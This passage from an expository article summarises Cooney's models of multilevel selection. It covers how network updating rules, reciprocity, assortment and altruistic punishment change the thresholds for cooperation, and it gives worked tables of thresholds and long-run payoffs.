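The threshold falls to zero at F = c/b, and cooperators win in every mixed group when F is higher. In the running example, the threshold is 0.17 when F = 0.2.

### Interaction on a network

Suppose that each member of a group has k neighbours, with k at least 3, and interacts only with them. Whether this helps cooperators depends on how individuals replace each other. Cooney uses equations by Ohtsuki and Nowak for three rules:

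- Death–birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with chances proportional to payoff.
- Birth–death: an individual reproduces with probability proportional to payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Imitation: a random individual keeps its type or copies a neighbour's, again in proportion to payoff.

All three mechanisms leave the group's average payoff in the donation game at (b − c)x but change how fast defectors replace cooperators. The table gives the defectors' effective advantage in a group of cooperators, and the corresponding quantities for the other mechanisms. The thresholds are for the running example with a, q, δ or F equal to 0.2, or with four neighbours.

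| Mechanism | π(1) | λ* | Full cooperation is stable within groups if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | 0.5 | Never |
| Assortment | c − ab | 0.2 | a > c/b |
| Indirect reciprocity | c − qb | 0.2 | q > c/b |
| Direct reciprocity | (c − δb)/(1 − δ) | 0.2 | δ > c/b |
| Other-regarding preferences | (c − Fb)/(1 + F) | 0.17 | F > c/b |
| Network, death–birth | k(kc − b)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | 0.2 | b/c > k |
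| Network, imitation | k[(k + 2)c − b]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | 0.43 | b/c > k + 2 |
| Network, birth–death | kc/(k − 2) | 1 | Never |

Under birth–death updating, a network always makes cooperation harder. The threshold doubles when each individual has four neighbours and triples when each has three. For a given λ, a network lowers the required benefit-to-cost ratio only if the number of neighbours, k, is greater than 2λ/θ under death–birth updating or 6λ/θ under imitation updating.

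In a single group with the death–birth rule, cooperation requires b/c above k, so having fewer neighbours always lowers the threshold. When selection between groups is strong, having fewer neighbours does not always lower it. The table shows the required b/c for θ = 1.

| Neighbours | Single group | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 1.545 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.500 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.60 | 1.483 |
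| 20 | 20 | 2.82 | 1.490 |
| The whole group | No ratio is enough | 3.00 | 1.500 |

When λ = 2, three neighbours are worse than no network. Seven or eight are best, but they lower the required ratio by only about 1 per cent. A sparse network makes a substantial difference mainly when selection between groups is weak.

The network results are also less secure than the others. Ohtsuki and Nowak's equations assume weak selection within groups and use an approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours. Cooney warns that adding selection between groups to these equations may require that selection to be weak too.

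### Games in which mixed groups do best

With assortment, reciprocity or punishment, the average payoff in the donation game still approaches b − c per round as λ grows. However, these mechanisms might remove the payoff ceiling in games where mixed groups earn more than all-cooperator groups.

Consider again the game with γ = 1.5, in which the best group has 75 per cent cooperators and a payoff of 0.5625, while an all-cooperator group earns 0.5. With assortment a, the group payoff becomes

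a × 0.5x + (1 − a)(1.5x − x²).

At a = 0.5, average payoff is highest in all-cooperator groups and no longer in mixed ones. As λ grows, the population approaches full cooperation instead of 50 per cent cooperators. Cooney describes this as erasing the shadow of lower-level selection. But the population's average payoff still approaches 0.5, no higher than it would be without assortment. Assortment makes mixed groups less productive because cooperators and defectors meet less often, and this closes the gap between the most productive composition and the one the population reaches.

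| Mechanism, for γ = 1.5 | All-cooperator groups do best if | Full cooperation is stable within groups if |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment | a ≥ 0.5 | a > 0.8 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q ≥ 0.33 | q > 0.8 |
| Network | k = 3 | Never |
| Other-regarding preferences | Never | Never for F up to 1 |

Reciprocity makes all-cooperator groups the best at a lower probability than assortment does, and Cooney proves this for every Prisoner's Dilemma in which mixed groups do best. For θ = 1, the threshold is 4 − 5a or 4 − 5q when a or q is below two thirds. When a or q is between two thirds and 0.8, assortment turns the game into a Hawk–Dove game with a stable mixture inside each group, while under reciprocity defectors still have the advantage everywhere.

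A mechanism can make full cooperation the best outcome for a group while making any cooperation harder to sustain. Under the death–birth rule, a network in which each individual has three neighbours does both, raising the threshold from 4 to 4.75.

Other-regarding preferences do not change the group payoff at any composition, but they can change the composition that selection within groups leads to. With the weighted payoffs, this game has a stable mixture within groups once F exceeds 0.4. When F is above 0.75, groups at this mixture earn more than all-cooperator groups, and a population that starts evenly spread settles there whatever λ is. At F = 1, where individuals value a partner's payoff as much as their own, the mixture has 75 per cent cooperators and the population earns 0.5625, which is above the ceiling. This does not contradict Cooney and Mori's theorem, because the theorem requires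 defectors to have the advantage at every composition.

### Altruistic punishment

In public goods experiments, groups often cooperate more when their members can pay to punish defectors. This punishment is called altruistic because the punisher pays for it while the whole group benefits. In 2003, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson published simulations of cultural evolution in which altruistic punishment and contests between groups together sustained cooperation even where punishment alone did not.

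*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* studies this combination using the equation for pairwise contests. Each group contains defectors and punishers. Punishers help everyone, as cooperators do in the donation game, and also punish:

- A punisher reduces the payoff of each defector it meets by p.
- It pays h for each defector it meets, the cost of carrying out the punishment.
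- It pays a fixed cost v even if it meets no defectors, for example to monitor others.

If x is now the fraction of punishers, a punisher earns bx − c − v − h(1 − x) on average and a defector earns (b − p)x. The defector's advantage is

π(x) = c + v + h − (p + h)x,

so π(1) is c + v − p. The cost h drops out because a group of punishers has no one to punish. If p exceeds c + v, such a group can resist defectors, and the game resembles a Stag Hunt.

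Boyd and colleagues assumed that a group's chance of winning rises linearly with its share of members who contribute. Under that rule, Cooney's threshold and the average share of punishers above it are

λ* = θ(c + v − p) and 1 − θ(c + v − p)/λ.

Suppose c = 1, θ = 1 and λ = 0.8. Without punishment, the threshold is 1 and defectors take over. With p = 0.5 and no fixed cost, the threshold falls to 0.5 and punishers make up 37.5 per cent of the population. A fixed cost of 0.2 reduces their share to 12.5 per cent.

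These results mostly match the simulations, in which cooperation increased with the strength of punishment and the frequency of contests, and fixed costs made punishment hard to sustain in large groups. But cooperation in the simulations also declined as the cost of punishing rose, whereas in Cooney's formulas for this rule the cost per defector, h, affects neither the threshold nor the average share of punishers.

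A model with only defectors and punishers leaves out individuals who cooperate but do not punish. If punishing lowers fitness by a fixed amount, these cooperators outbreed punishers, and defectors spread once punishers are rare. A group containing all three types can therefore end up with only defectors, even when p is well above c + v. If punishers lose fitness only for each defector they meet, cooperators have no advantage over them in a group without defectors. But cooperators can still replace punishers by chance until there are too few punishers to keep defectors from invading again.

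### When stronger punishment lowers payoffs

Cooney also considers contests that depend on average payoffs. A group of composition x beats one of composition y with probability

½ + ½[G(x) − G(y)]/M,

where M is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that any group could have. The threshold and the average payoff above it are then

λ* = θ(c + v − p)M/(b − c − v) and (b − c − v)(1 − λ*/λ).

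Stronger punishment reduces c + v − p, but it can also increase M. In a group with few punishers, punishment lowers payoffs and members receive little help, so they can earn less than members of an all-defector group. As M grows, a given difference in payoff has less effect on who wins. If the fixed cost leaves all-punisher groups only slightly better off than all-defector groups, the increase in M can outweigh the smaller temptation to defect. The table uses one of Cooney's examples, with b = 2, c = 1, v = 0.925, h = 0, θ = 2 and λ = 10.

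| Punishment p | Payoff of the worst possible group | λ* | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 6.3 | 0.028 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 7.1 | 0.022 |
| 1.5 | −0.34 | 4.7 | 0.040 |
| 1.8 | −0.41 | 1.6 | 0.063 |

Once p exceeds 1.925, punishers take over at any positive λ but earn only 0.075, whereas a population of defectors and ordinary cooperators would earn 0.8 for the same λ and θ.

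With a smaller fixed cost, punishment can be worthwhile when contests are rare. For v = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a population with punishers earns more than one with ordinary cooperators if λ is between about 0.7 and 5.9. When λ is larger, selection between groups sustains cooperation well enough without punishment, so the fixed cost is wasted.

In Cooney's examples, a higher cost per defector, h, increased the share of punishers but lowered the average payoff, because mixed groups became even less productive.

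Whether payoff falls as punishment gets stronger depends on the rule for contests. It cannot fall in the original model, in which each group copies itself at its own rate. Cooney also found no fall in simulations with the Fermi rule, where the average payoff and the share of punishers rose with p. The conjectured threshold for that rule is θ(c + v − p)/tanh(s[b − c − v]), which does not contain M. Dividing by M is hard to justify biologically, because it makes the outcome of every contest depend on the worst possible group, even if no such group exists in the population.
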